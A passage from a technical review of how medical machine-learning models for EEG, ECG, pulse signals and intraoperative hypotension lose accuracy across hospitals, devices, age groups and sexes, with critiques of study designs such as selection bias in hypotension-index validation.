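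But the models lost just as large a share of their performance on the adults from Siena as on the newborns. One of the six models had trained on recordings from Siena, and without it the share kept there drops to about 42%. Differences in electrodes, types of seizure or expert annotation can evidently reduce performance as much as a change from older patients to newborns.

*NeuroAtlas* also includes two collections of EEGs that doctors labelled normal or abnormal. REVE had an AUROC of 0.90 on the collection from Temple University in the United States, where about half the recordings are abnormal, and 0.85 on the one from Karachi, where 17% are. Kontras and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each collection, so the 0.05 gap was not caused by moving a trained classifier from one hospital to another. It could come from harder cases or noisier labels in Karachi, or from having fewer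 abnormal recordings there to train on.

### From the size of a loss to its cause

The size of a drop in performance is useful to a hospital only if the model was tested somewhere with similar patients and equipment. Finding the cause of the drop takes more comparisons, such as training a model at each of several hospitals and testing every model at every hospital. If all the models do badly at one hospital, including the model trained there, its patients are hard to classify or its labels are unreliable. If only the models trained elsewhere do badly, they don't fit that hospital's data.

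That still doesn't show whether the mismatch comes from the patients, the machines or the labels, because all three differ between hospitals. Recording the same people on both hospitals' machines would isolate the effect of the equipment, and having one panel of experts relabel both sets of recordings would isolate the effect of the labels.

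## Predicting low blood pressure in the operating theatre and in intensive care

In forecasts of low blood pressure, the correct answer comes from a fixed rule applied to the pressure trace, so it doesn't depend on who wrote the diagnosis. Most studies define hypotension as a mean arterial pressure (MAP, the average over the whole heartbeat) below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. A model usually has to predict it 5 to 15 minutes ahead, so staff have time to give fluid or a drug.

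Most models that predict low blood pressure use the pressure itself, measured by a catheter in an artery, unlike the networks that estimate pressure from the pulse. *A Self-Adaptive Frequency Domain Network for Continuous Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction* (2025) lists earlier networks that used 30 or 90 seconds of the pressure wave. Adding other signals can help a little. *Predicting intraoperative hypotension using deep learning with waveforms of arterial blood pressure* compared combinations of arterial pressure, ECG and EEG in 14,140 surgical patients, and pressure with EEG gave the best predictions at every interval from 3 to 15 minutes ahead. The EEG probably helps because it reflects the depth of anaesthesia. If so, it may help less in intensive care.

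### Why pressure falls

Under anaesthesia, blood pressure falls mainly because the drugs widen the blood vessels and weaken or slow the heart, or because the patient loses blood. In intensive care, a common cause is sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that widens the vessels and lets fluid leak out of them. Pressure can also fall when staff reduce the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that tightens the vessels.

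Jian, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for such causes in the data in *Deep learning model to identify and validate hypotension endotypes*. Some of the researchers work for Edwards Lifesciences, which sells a hypotension predictor. For each moment of low pressure, they calculated heart rate, the volume of blood pumped per beat, the variation in that volume, and the resistance of the blood vessels. A neural network compressed these four values to two, and a clustering method then sorted the results into groups without a preset number of groups. Four groups fitted best in 871 surgical patients. The table gives each group's share of the low-pressure measurements.

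| | Surgery, 871 patients | Surgery, 1,000 other patients | Intensive care, 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widened vessels | 35% | 29% | 40% |
| Too little blood volume | 32% | 31% | 48% |
| Weakened heart | 22% | 21% | 10% |
| Slow heart | 11% | 19% | 2% |

Jian and colleagues report the same four types in both settings. The evidence is good for surgery, because they repeated the clustering on the second group of surgical patients and again found four types. For intensive care, they applied the model already fitted to surgical patients. That model can only sort measurements into those four types, so it would have put measurements reflecting a cause found only in intensive care into one of them.

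The shares are more useful for judging a forecasting model. A weakened or slow heart accounts for 33% to 40% of low-pressure measurements in surgery but under 13% in intensive care. A network trained in theatre might learn to treat a slowing heart as a warning, which would then be of little use in intensive care. But the slow-heart share differs as much between the two surgical groups as between the first of them and intensive care, so the mix of causes also varies between surgical groups.

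### Patients who are easy to classify

Much of the accuracy reported for these models comes from patients whose pressure is already low. A study from Linz in Austria, *Mean arterial pressure is all you need in a machine learning model*, used 2,346 patients from its own hospital, 4,741 from MIMIC-III and 3,357 from VitalDB. The models received only past MAP values, from up to 20 minutes. On the Linz patients they had these AUROCs:

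| Minutes ahead | All patients | Only patients with MAP above 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.963 | 0.856 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.837 |
| 15 | 0.934 | 0.821 |
| 20 | 0.923 | 0.804 |

Leaving out patients who are already hypotensive, and so need no forecast, lowers AUROC by more than 0.1. Using the last measured MAP as the score does nearly as well as the models, which improve AUROC by at most 0.006 in all patients and 0.051 in those above 65 mmHg. These results come only from Linz, so they don't show how much worse a model performs when it is moved between MIMIC's intensive care and VitalDB's operating theatres.

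The Hypotension Prediction Index, an Edwards product, combines 23 features of the arterial wave and had an AUROC of 0.95 five minutes ahead in its original external test. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, traced much of this performance to how its developers chose the examples. Positive examples were taken 5, 10 or 15 minutes before hypotension, at any pressure, while negative examples were taken at the midpoint of a half-hour in which MAP stayed above 75 mmHg. Any example with a MAP below 75 was therefore certain to be positive. Enevoldsen and Vistisen compare this to removing everyone under 60 from the negative group, which would let a model predict hypotension for every younger patient and always be right.

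A rough calculation, not taken from their paper, illustrates the effect. Suppose MAP averages 74 mmHg before a fall and 84 mmHg at other times, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. MAP alone then has an AUROC of 0.76. Discarding the negative examples below 75 mmHg raises the AUROC to 0.85 without any change in the patients or the predictor, and an alarm set to sound below 75 mmHg then catches 54% of the falls with no false alarms.

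Of the eight later validation studies that Enevoldsen and Vistisen found, three used the same selection and three more had results that looked similarly distorted. One study avoided the problem by taking its negative examples from before the stable period, and found an AUROC of 0.768, but it had only 77 hypotensive events. Only one of the eight compared the index with current MAP. The index did much better (0.926 against 0.807), but its curve had the same suspicious shape. The share of alarms that are correct is also meaningless in most of these studies, because the researchers chose how many positive and negative examples to include. Enevoldsen and Vistisen recommend starting from each alarm and checking whether hypotension follows.

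In *The Effect of Selection Bias*, Yang, Celi and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in a deep learning model, using real-world samples from a public database. The selection rule is especially troublesome when comparing cohorts, because it discards far more of one hospital's data than of another's.

### Stockholm and Seoul

Chaari, Winski and colleagues (2025), in *Towards reliable prediction of intraoperative hypotension*, kept the middle range. They used 419 patients who had abdominal surgery at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, 438 VitalDB patients who had similar operations in Seoul, and 1,526 who had other operations there. In Stockholm, 49% of the periods without hypotension had a MAP between 65 and 75 mmHg, compared with 18% to 20% in Seoul, possibly because anaesthetists in Stockholm aim for a lower pressure.

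A convolutional network used 20 seconds of the arterial wave to predict whether hypotension would begin in the next five minutes. The table gives its AUROC, and the last row gives the result for current MAP alone.

| Trained on | Stockholm | Seoul, similar operations | Seoul, other operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 0.644 | 0.683 | 0.706 |
| Seoul, similar operations | 0.633 | 0.803 | 0.806 |
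| Seoul, other operations | 0.638 | 0.792 | 0.806 |
| Current MAP alone | 0.619 | 0.785 | 0.798 |

Chaari and colleagues conclude that training on many borderline cases made the Stockholm network more robust, because its score rises in Seoul while the Seoul networks' scores fall in Stockholm. Comparison with locally trained networks suggests instead that the Seoul networks transfer better. In Stockholm, they score about 0.01 worse than the local network. In Seoul, the Stockholm network scores 0.10 to 0.12 worse than the local networks, and worse than using the current pressure as the predictor. Current pressure is a weak predictor in Stockholm, so the network trained there probably learned to rely on it less.

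Falls were harder to predict in some groups mainly because blood pressure before a fall was closer to its level at other times. In Seoul, average MAP was 11 to 12 mmHg lower before a fall than at other times, and in Stockholm only 2.4 mmHg lower. (A table in the paper gives larger gaps, 16 to 19 mmHg in Seoul and 5.0 mmHg in Stockholm.) When Chaari and colleagues resampled the data so that the gap was 5.0 mmHg in every group, AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.73 in all three. How a hospital manages blood pressure can therefore change a model's AUROC by 0.16 even if the model analyses the waveform equally well.

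They also pooled the three groups and trained networks on either patients aged 18 to 55 or patients aged 67 or over. These networks had AUROCs of 0.750 and 0.749 respectively on older patients, and 0.809 and 0.802 on younger patients. Low blood pressure was harder to predict in older patients whichever age group the network had trained on, so adding more older patients to the training data would probably not help much. Some of the age gap could come from differences between the hospitals, because the Stockholm patients were older on average as well as harder to predict for. Restricting the test to patients in the same class of general fitness changed AUROC by at most 0.015.

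Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VitalBench*, also moved models between operating theatres, but forecast vital signs in general, 1 to 30 minutes ahead. They used 962 operations from VitalDB and 3,221 from a medical centre in Irvine, California. Their best model had an average error of 0.051 in California after training in Seoul, against 0.048 after training in California. In the other direction there was no loss, with an error of 0.046 either way. (The paper describes the errors as being in each vital sign's own units, but they must be on a common scale, since an error of 0.05 mmHg is implausible.)

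Other models' errors rose more when they were trained in Seoul and tested in California. FourierGNN's error, for example, rose by 23%, from 0.057 to 0.070. Cai and colleagues think this direction was harder because the Seoul dataset is smaller. So a change of country, patients and recording system can reduce accuracy only slightly when the setting stays surgical, at least for a good model and when accuracy is averaged over many vital signs. The Stockholm network's result in Seoul suggests that accuracy could fall more for hypotension than it does on average.

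### Changes in drug doses

In *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models*, Xu, Konz and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of a change in drug treatment with that of differences between patients. Their models predict a patient's next vital signs from earlier ones and the drugs given. The data cover 42,374 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III and the newer MIMIC-IV, and 5,391 surgical cases in VitalDB.

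The main comparison uses MIMIC-IV patients with circulatory disease. Xu and colleagues trained a model on patients in one age band and tested it on the others. They did the same with patients grouped by type of disease, by period and by drug dose. The table gives the root mean squared error averaged over nine vital signs, each in its own unit. This measure counts large errors more heavily than MAE does. PatchTST is a general forecasting network, and PhysioWorld is Xu and colleagues' own model.

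| | No shift | Age | Disease | Period | Vasopressor dose | Sedative dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 10.57 | 10.86 | 11.07 | 10.86 | 10.83 | 10.91 |
| PatchTST | 8.93 | 9.68 | 9.18 | 8.92 | 12.15 | 11.60 |
| PhysioWorld | 7.95 | 8.41 | 8.26 | 8.15 | 9.42 | 9.21 |

PatchTST's error rises by 8% when the age group changes and by 36% when the vasopressor dose changes. The larger rise makes it less accurate than repeating the last value. The error in the first row hardly changes, so the patients in the dose tests weren't much harder to predict. However, the dose tests compare the quarter of treated patients on the lowest doses with the quarter on the highest and leave out everyone between, while the age tests include neighbouring bands such as 50–60 and 60–70. A wider age gap might have raised the error more.

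The damage probably occurs because doctors give vasopressors when pressure is falling, so a network can learn to associate high doses with low pressure, even though the drugs raise it. When Xu and colleagues set the doses to zero, PatchTST's predictions moved in the direction expected from pharmacology only 36% of the time. PhysioWorld runs each prediction with and without the drugs, treats the difference as the drugs' effect, and corrects it where its direction contradicts a list of 70 known effects. Its predictions moved in the expected direction 86% of the time. PhysioWorld did worse with all 70 rules reversed than with no rules, so the gain depends on the pharmacology being right.

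Xu and colleagues trained and tested within each database and did not transfer a model from MIMIC to VitalDB. Too few VitalDB patients received vasopressors for a dose comparison. For sedatives in VitalDB, PhysioWorld's advantage over the closest alternative was 0.07 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.20). The result suggests, though only indirectly, that a difference in drug practice could matter more than a difference in age when a model moves between theatre and intensive care.

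### Pretraining on both settings

A model can also learn from patients in both operating theatres and intensive care before being trained to predict hypotension. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Cardiorespiratory Foundation Model Pretrained on Ten Physiological Signals*, built CARMEN, a network that learned from unlabelled recordings by filling in missing stretches, among other tasks. Its ten signals include arterial pressure, ECG, PPG and airflow. About 77% of the recording time came from intensive care, where 725 patients died, and the rest from operating theatres.

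Lee and colleagues then froze CARMEN and trained a simple classifier on its output to predict hypotension five minutes ahead in 2,657 VitalDB patients. It reached an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.888 for the same network trained from scratch, so pretraining added little when labelled examples were plentiful (there were 651,399). The large amount of intensive-care data in the pretraining did no visible harm either. This is still a weak test of transfer between settings, because the final classifier was trained on surgical patients and the pretraining included theatre recordings made at the same Seoul hospital about nine years later.

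CARMEN beat three other pretrained models by at least 0.23 on this task, mainly because of how it handles the pressure level. Many networks rescale each stretch of signal to the same average and spread, which removes some differences between patients and monitors. Rescaling also makes a pressure wave averaging 55 mmHg look like one of the same shape averaging 85 mmHg. CARMEN rescales too, but feeds the original average and spread back into every layer. In a smaller training run, leaving out that step lowered AUROC for hypotension from 0.894 to 0.782. Hypotension followed 29.9% of recordings with an average MAP below 65 mmHg, but the network without the step predicted only 7.2%.

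## Experiments that change one feature of the training group

An experiment on the training group can keep the hospital, monitors and treatments the same, but researchers also have to control the amount of data and other differences between patients. Suppose they train a network on recordings from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, then remove the women and retrain. If the new network does worse on women, the reason may be that its training data included none, or just that it had half as much data. If the women were also older than the men, the reason may be that removing them took out most of the older patients.

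*An investigation into the impact of deep learning model choice* (2023), a study of outlining the heart on MRI scans, avoids these problems. Its five training sets each contain 176 people, and the share of women ranges from none to all. Each man is matched with a woman within a year of his age, and each sex is half Black and half White. The test group of 84 people has the same balance. Most experiments on ECG, EEG and PPG leave at least one other difference between the training sets.

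### Age groups, machines and laboratories

In *WOODS*, Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) built ten benchmarks for models that work on signals and other sequences, and three of them use EEG. For each EEG benchmark, they divided the recordings into domains, trained a network by ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM) on all domains but one, and tested it on the one left out. For comparison, they trained on all the domains and measured accuracy on held-out recordings from the same test domain. Because both tests use the same domain, the gap between the results doesn't depend on whether that domain is harder than the others.

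| Task | Domains | People | Domain included in training | Domain left out | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep stages | 4 age groups | 100 | 72.5% | 67.3% | 5.2 |
| Sleep stages | 5 recording machines | 41 | 75.1% | 62.8% | 12.3 |
| Imagined left or right hand movement | 3 research groups | 215 | 73.6% | 64.3% | 9.3 |

The raw drop in accuracy is more than twice as large for a new machine as for a new age group, but the three tasks have different baselines. Guessing between two possible hand movements is right half the time, whereas always answering with the most common of the six sleep stages would be right about 37% of the time. As a share of the accuracy above those baselines, the drop is about 15% for age groups, 32% for machines and 39% for research groups.

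The groups in the machine test also differ in age and sex. The five people recorded on Machine C have a mean age of 73, and this machine has by far the largest gap, 23 points. Machine B has the second largest, 16 points, and its five sleepers are all men, with a mean age of 26. The other three machines each recorded between 8 and 13 people of both sexes, with mean ages from 31 to 37, and their gaps average 7.3 points. Groups of five are too small to show whether age or sex caused the larger gaps, but much of the apparent difference between machines, and between ages, comes from these two groups.

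The age test has similar problems. The next table lists its four groups and their shares of wakefulness and deep sleep, calculated from the label counts in the paper.

| Age group | People | Mean age | Awake | Deep sleep | Accuracy, group included | Accuracy, group left out | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40 | 32 | 27.6 | 16% | 14% | 74.1% | 65.9% | 8.2 |
| 40–60 | 29 | 53.3 | 29% | 7% | 74.2% | 70.6% | 3.6 |
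| 60–80 | 23 | 69.2 | 28% | 8% | 72.4% | 68.5% | 3.9 |
| 80–100 | 16 | 90.5 | 48% | 3% | 69.2% | 64.2% | 5.0 |

The gaps are largest for the youngest and oldest groups, as we would expect if the network performs poorly on ages outside its training range. When either middle group is left out, the training data still include both younger and older people. However, the youngest group is also the largest, so leaving it out removes nearly a third of the people from training.

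Age is also linked to equipment, because the recordings come from two collections made with different machines and different people. *U-Sleep’s resilience to AASM guidelines* (Fiorillo, Monachino and colleagues, 2023) lists mean ages of 59 and 40 for the two collections. The youngest group therefore probably contains a disproportionate number of recordings from the second machine, in which case leaving that group out also reduces the share of training recordings from that machine.

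The length of the recordings also varies with age. Dividing the number of half-minute stretches by the number of nights gives about 8.4 hours a night in the youngest group and 13.8 in the oldest. The oldest group's recordings must include many hours outside a normal night's sleep, which would partly explain why that group is awake 48% of the time. Ageing also explains some of it. *Sleep and Aging. A Polysomnographic Follow‐Up Study, Some 40 Years Later* found that wakefulness rose from 7% to 25% of time in bed, while deep sleep fell from 19% to 3%. But the scoring rules may cause some of the fall in deep sleep. *Is it time to revisit the scoring of slow wave (N3) sleep?* argues that the minimum wave height for deep sleep, which experts set mainly using recordings of men, can create artificial age trends in women.

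The reference accuracy of 72.5% may also be too high, because the paper doesn't specify that all of a person's recordings stay on one side of the split between training and validation. If they don't, the network was trained on other parts of the same nights it was validated on, and some of the gap comes from testing on new people instead of new ages. The smaller training set and the change of machine would also enlarge the gap. Age alone probably lowers this network's accuracy by less than five percentage points, and robust-training algorithms recovered at most about half of that loss.

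### Age ranges within one hospital

*Age-integrated artificial intelligence framework for sleep stage classification* (Kang, An and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a fixed sample size. Its 139 participants came from one hospital in Seoul and were all recorded with the same system. One model was trained on the 69 people aged 18 to 45, another on the 70 people aged 46 to 65, and a general model on both groups. The models were small neural networks and older machine-learning methods that used 48 measures of EEG frequency.

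The model trained on younger people performed about as well as the general one, even though it was trained on half as many people. The model trained on older people did worse. This may be because the older group had fewer than half as many examples of deep sleep, 1,181 stretches against 2,502. The groups also differed in sex, with women making up 34% of the older group and 12% of the younger. The older group's mean age was only 52, so the experiment doesn't show how a model trained on people in their thirties would perform on people in their eighties.

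Fiorillo and colleagues covered a much wider age range, with 8,884 recordings of people aged 0 to 91 from the university hospital in Bern. They used U-Sleep, a large network that labels sleep stages across a whole night from EEG and eye-movement signals. After pretraining it on public datasets, they trained one version further on Bern recordings from all ages, and seven other copies on a single age group each. Neither these seven copies nor a simpler split into children and adults significantly improved performance in any age group.

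Each copy trained on a single age group had less data, which could have cancelled any benefit from specialising. But Fiorillo and colleagues also trained a version on all the recordings, with each person's age group as an extra input, and that didn't help either. A large network trained on all ages can apparently handle them together without being given each person's age group.

Leaving an age group out of training matters more. When the Bern training data contained only adults, U-Sleep seemed to recognise REM sleep (the stage with rapid eye movements) less accurately in small children. This is probably partly because the label is defined differently for them. The scoring rules for small children rely heavily on irregular breathing during REM sleep, and U-Sleep doesn't receive a breathing signal.

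Training U-Sleep on patients with a wide age range at one hospital, in Bern, did not make it accurate elsewhere. Fiorillo and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of each sleep stage that a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct. U-Sleep trained from scratch on the Bern data scored 77.6 there and 69.9 on the public datasets, where a version trained on those datasets scored 76.5. The version trained on the public datasets scored 72.5 in Bern, 5.1 points below the version trained there. The Bern patients varied widely in age and had a full range of sleep disorders, so a lack of variety in age or illness probably does not explain most of the loss. Differences in electrodes and local scoring habits are more plausible explanations.

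### Changing only the age mix of the test patients

Another approach is to keep the trained network and the hospital data fixed and change only the share of older patients in the test set. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues did this in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024), using PTB-XL, a German collection of 21,837 ten-second ECGs. The network was used to detect four kinds of abnormality: conduction disturbances, heart attacks, thickened heart muscle, and changes in the ST segment and T wave. Blaas and colleagues drew 10,000 test samples for each age mix, with between 25% and 90% of the recordings coming from patients over 74.

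Their theory explains why this could matter even if no individual patient changes. Let $y$ be the diagnosis, $x$ the ECG and $v$ the patient's age group. The probability of the diagnosis given the ECG alone is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_v P(y \mid x, v)\,P(v \mid x)$$

Suppose each diagnosis is as common at a given age in one cohort as in the other, and people with the same age and diagnosis have similar ECGs in both. Then the probability of a diagnosis given the ECG and age, $P(y \mid x, v)$, stays the same. But the probability of an age given the ECG, $P(v \mid x)$, changes, because an ambiguous ECG is more likely to come from an old person when most patients are old. The best prediction for that ECG therefore changes, unless the model also receives the patient's age. In one simulation, a high reading indicated disease in one group and health in the other. A model that didn't receive each person's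 group did worse than chance when the second group made up 40% of people in training but more than 80% in testing.

The effect was milder in the real ECGs. As the share of older patients rose, accuracy fell for all four abnormalities and AUROC fell for all except conduction disturbances. Some of the fall in accuracy was due to the abnormalities being more common in older people, rather than to the network. For thickened heart muscle, the accuracy of the baseline that ignores the ECG also fell, from 0.88 to 0.84. Giving the network each patient's age produced small, inconsistent gains and did not harm the results.

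Blaas and colleagues suggest that the diseases affect the ECG much more strongly than age affects the chance of disease, so age adds little. The ECG also already contains information about age, as a network could explain 64% of the variance in age from the signal. They could not train a comparison network on a mostly older group because the remaining recordings, about 3,500, were too few. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the decline came from the mismatch with training and how much from older patients being harder to diagnose.

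### From adults to children

Applying a model trained on adults to children is an extreme test of a change in age. The Wake Forest model for heart failure was trained on adults with a mean age of around 60. *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence* (Karabayir and Akbilgic, 2025) compares its results for adults and children in one Tennessee health system, using ECGs recorded with the same software.

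| Condition | AUROC, adults | AUROC, children (95% interval) | ECGs from children with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ejection fraction | 0.92 | 0.97 (0.96–0.99) | 60 |
| Mildly reduced ejection fraction | 0.76 | 0.71 (0.65–0.79) | 45 |
| Heart failure with normal ejection fraction | 0.73 | 0.64 (0.56–0.74) | 37 |

HealthDay's figures for children, given earlier, are actually for the Tennessee adults. The pattern across the three conditions is similar, but the differences are now between patients in a single health system.

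The two declines are uncertain, because the intervals for children include the adult results. A single-lead ECG version of the model had a slightly higher AUROC for mildly reduced ejection fraction in children (0.77) than in adults (0.75).

The model may have used age as a shortcut to detect heart failure with a normal ejection fraction. Adults with this condition were on average 13 years older than those without heart disease, so signs of an older heart would help the model identify them. The affected children were slightly younger than the unaffected ones (7.5 years against 8.7), so the same signs would make its predictions less accurate. But this shortcut can't explain the result for mildly reduced ejection fraction, where the affected children were six years older than the others and AUROC still appeared to fall.

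Training on adults does not seem to have made networks worse at detecting a low ejection fraction in children. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Electrocardiography* describes a network trained on 92,377 children's ECGs that detected a weak left ventricle with an AUROC above 0.92. The comparison is loose because the patients came from different hospitals. Testing the adult-trained and child-trained networks on the same children would show whether either performs better.

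### Men, women and the sex ratio

Experiments that vary the sex ratio at a fixed sample size seem to be very rare for ECG, EEG and PPG. The closest ones train separate models for men and women. *Deep neural networks can predict mortality from 12-lead electrocardiogram voltage data* (2019) used ECGs from 397,840 patients and found that separate models did not improve AUROC, though it gives no figures. This suggests that one network can learn from both sexes without performing worse on either. However, each separate model still had plenty of data, so the result does not show how a network would perform if one sex were scarce.

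Smaller studies are harder to interpret. In *CoAt-Mixer*, a model for detecting thickened heart muscle had an AUROC of 0.836 on the full dataset, 0.826 on men and 0.772 on women. The numbers of men and women differed, so the lower result for women could come from less training data or from signs of the disease that are harder to detect in women.

*CLEP-GAN* (2025) describes a network that reconstructs an ECG from a pulse signal. Adding men to the training data raised the error for one woman by 27%, and single-sex training was also slightly better for men. The study used only 42 recordings, 16 from men and 26 from women, with two of the men's reserved for testing, so one unusual heartbeat pattern could account for the result. In a large study, the result would be striking because more training data usually helps.

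*SE-Diff* (2025) changed the sex ratio of ECG training data, reducing men to a tenth of the number of women. A classifier trained on this data to identify the patient's sex had an AUROC of 0.46 on a balanced test set, compared with 0.62 after balanced training. Because sex was the label, reducing the number of men made one answer rare, so the experiment doesn't show how a shortage of men affects a diagnosis. Even with balanced data, the classifier was weak compared with other networks, which reach about 0.95 on this task.

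Experiments on medical images are better controlled, though their results may not apply to signals. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) varied the sex ratio in training for six diseases on chest X-rays. In most cases, accuracy was not higher for the sex in the majority, so imbalance can't be the only cause of unequal accuracy. For a collapsed lung, accuracy was higher for men in one dataset and for women in the other, whatever the ratio. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), a standard model was about equally accurate for both sexes when the training data were balanced or mildly uneven, but a substantial gap appeared when 95% or more of the training patients were men.

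The skin study suggests that the small difference in the share of women between the two halves of PulseDB would do little harm in training, because a substantial gap appeared only when women were nearly absent. No similar experiment seems to have measured this effect for blood pressure models.

### Pretraining on four hospital cohorts

*Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models* (Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on the makeup of a training group. The experiment studied pretraining on unlabelled recordings and used 5.2 million ECGs from Boston, Nashville, Shanghai and Brazil.

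They used contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise which recordings belong together. Each batch (the set of examples the network processes in one step) contained 1,024 ECGs, two from each of 512 patients. The network turns each ECG into a list of numbers, $z$. For two ECGs $i$ and $j$ from the same patient, training minimises

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

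where sim measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, and $\tau$ controls how heavily the most similar ones count. The loss is small when a patient's two ECGs are more similar to each other than to any other ECG in the batch.

Khattak and colleagues first pretrained one network on each of four cohorts and one on all four combined. They then froze the networks and trained small classifiers on their outputs to predict age and sex. They trained and tested these classifiers on a fixed number of ECGs from each of five cohorts: Boston, Brazil, Shanghai, PTB-XL and UK Biobank, a large group of British volunteers. The table gives averages over these five cohorts.

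| Pretrained on | Type of care | Patients | ECGs per patient | Age, MAE in years | Sex, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Hospital | 127,041 | 8.7 | 8.19 | 0.942 |
| Nashville | Hospital | 252,306 | 5.6 | 8.20 | 0.942 |
| Shanghai | Primary | 420,956 | 3.7 | 8.23 | 0.924 |
| Brazil | Primary | 424,577 | 2.6 | 8.40 | 0.934 |
| All four | Both | 1,224,880 | 4.2 | 7.86 | 0.955 |

Training on the two sicker cohorts gave slightly better features, even though they had fewer patients. Khattak and colleagues suggest this is because hospital patients' ECGs are more varied. The Nashville result is more convincing because Nashville was not one of the five test cohorts, so its features could not benefit from being tested on the cohort they were learned from. But the hospital patients also had more ECGs each, which gives contrastive learning more pairs to choose from. The experiment didn't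 separate the effect of illness from the effect of having more ECGs per patient, and the differences in age error are at most 0.2 years.

Mixing the cohorts improved these results but caused a failure in the next experiment, in which the classifiers were trained only on Boston patients and tested on the other cohorts. The experiment compared a network pretrained on batches that mixed ECGs from all four sources with one pretrained on batches that each came from a single source.

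| Tested on | Age MAE, mixed batches | Age MAE, single-source batches | Sex AUROC, mixed batches | Sex AUROC, single-source batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 7.88 | 7.83 | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Brazil | 24.00 | 7.93 | 0.598 | 0.927 |
| Shanghai | 14.47 | 7.24 | 0.652 | 0.935 |
| UK Biobank | 5.79 | 5.88 | 0.974 | 0.977 |
| PTB-XL | 7.79 | 7.68 | 0.937 | 0.947 |

(For Brazil and Shanghai, the paper's own table has slightly different values from its text, which are the ones used here.)

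An error of 24 years is far worse than predicting the average age for everyone. That would give an error of about 15 years if ages in the Brazilian cohort roughly follow a bell curve.

Mixed batches encourage this failure because recognising the hospital makes the pretraining task easier. Suppose a batch draws equally from four hospitals. A network that can't tell any ECGs apart has 1,023 equally likely candidates for a patient's second ECG, and its loss is $\ln 1023 \approx 6.9$. If it learns only to recognise each hospital's machines, it can rule out three quarters of the candidates, and the loss falls to about $\ln 255 \approx 5.5$ even though the network has learned nothing about hearts. When the whole batch comes from one hospital, recognising the hospital doesn't reduce the loss.

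The features then place Brazilian ECGs far from Boston ones, so a classifier trained only on Boston cannot be expected to give sensible answers for them. Its errors in Brazil also varied widely between ten training runs, with a 95% interval for the mean from 18 to 30 years. The classifier failed on Brazil and Shanghai but not on UK Biobank or PTB-XL. Only the first two had been part of pretraining, which trained the network to tell them apart from Boston.

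Khattak and colleagues believe that differences between recording devices contributed more to the error than demographics did. When they plotted the features on a two-dimensional map, the Brazilian ECGs formed two clusters that matched the two types of device, while patients of different ethnicities in Boston clustered together. Such maps can distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive. The recovery with single-source batches shows more clearly that differences in age, sex and illness alone can't account for the extra 16 years of error, because the cohorts differed just as much in both versions.

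A network trained on single-source batches can still use device differences within a hospital, such as those between the two device types in Brazil, although no clusters were visible on the map after this training. The method also hasn't solved the problem of a completely unfamiliar hospital, because the two cohorts on which performance recovered had supplied unlabelled ECGs for pretraining.

Age and sex were convenient targets because every cohort records them and they don't depend on a doctor's judgement, whereas a diagnosis can mean slightly different things in Boston and Brazil. However, features that transfer well for predicting age may not transfer well for detecting disease.

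## Accuracy by age, sex and blood pressure within one cohort

Few researchers retrain a network on matched groups of patients, but anyone who has tested a model can split the results by age, sex or blood pressure. If every recording comes from one hospital and one make of monitor, a gap in accuracy between groups can't be due to the equipment. It may still be due to the training data or to how hard each group's cases are.

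Chance can also produce a gap. When unaffected patients are plentiful, the standard error of an AUROC of $A$ depends mainly on $n$, the number of patients who have the condition. A common approximation is

$$\text{SE} \approx A\sqrt{\frac{1-A}{(1+A)\,n}}$$

For an AUROC of 0.80, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.03 with 400 affected patients and ±0.17 with ten. Thousands of recordings from the same ten patients would not narrow the interval much.

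### Heart rhythm from the pulse

Moulaeifard and colleagues split their benchmark results by age, sex and blood pressure. They used MIMIC-III-Ext-PPG, which has 6.4 million half-minute pulse recordings from 6,189 intensive-care patients. They trained XResNet1d101 to recognise heart rhythms and tested it on a fifth of the data, or about 1,240 patients. The table gives AUROC for atrial fibrillation, atrial flutter (a fast but more regular rhythm of the upper chambers) and ventricular tachycardia. A dash means there were too few recordings.

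| | Atrial fibrillation | Atrial flutter | Ventricular tachycardia |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test patients | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Low blood pressure | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Normal | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Elevated | 0.99 | 0.78 | – |
| Stage 1 hypertension | 0.99 | 0.80 | – |
| Stage 2 hypertension | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Heart rate under 60 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 60 to 100 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
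| Over 100 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Women | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Men | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Blood pressure makes little difference to the detection of atrial fibrillation. The pressure groups are less distinct than their names suggest, because a diastolic pressure under 60 mmHg is enough to count as low, as in a patient at 115/55. That cutoff is close to the average diastolic pressure of 61.6 in the MIMIC half of PulseDB. Only 2,391 of the 6,189 patients have pressure readings, and they may be easier cases than the rest, since the scores for four of the five pressure groups are above the overall 0.96.

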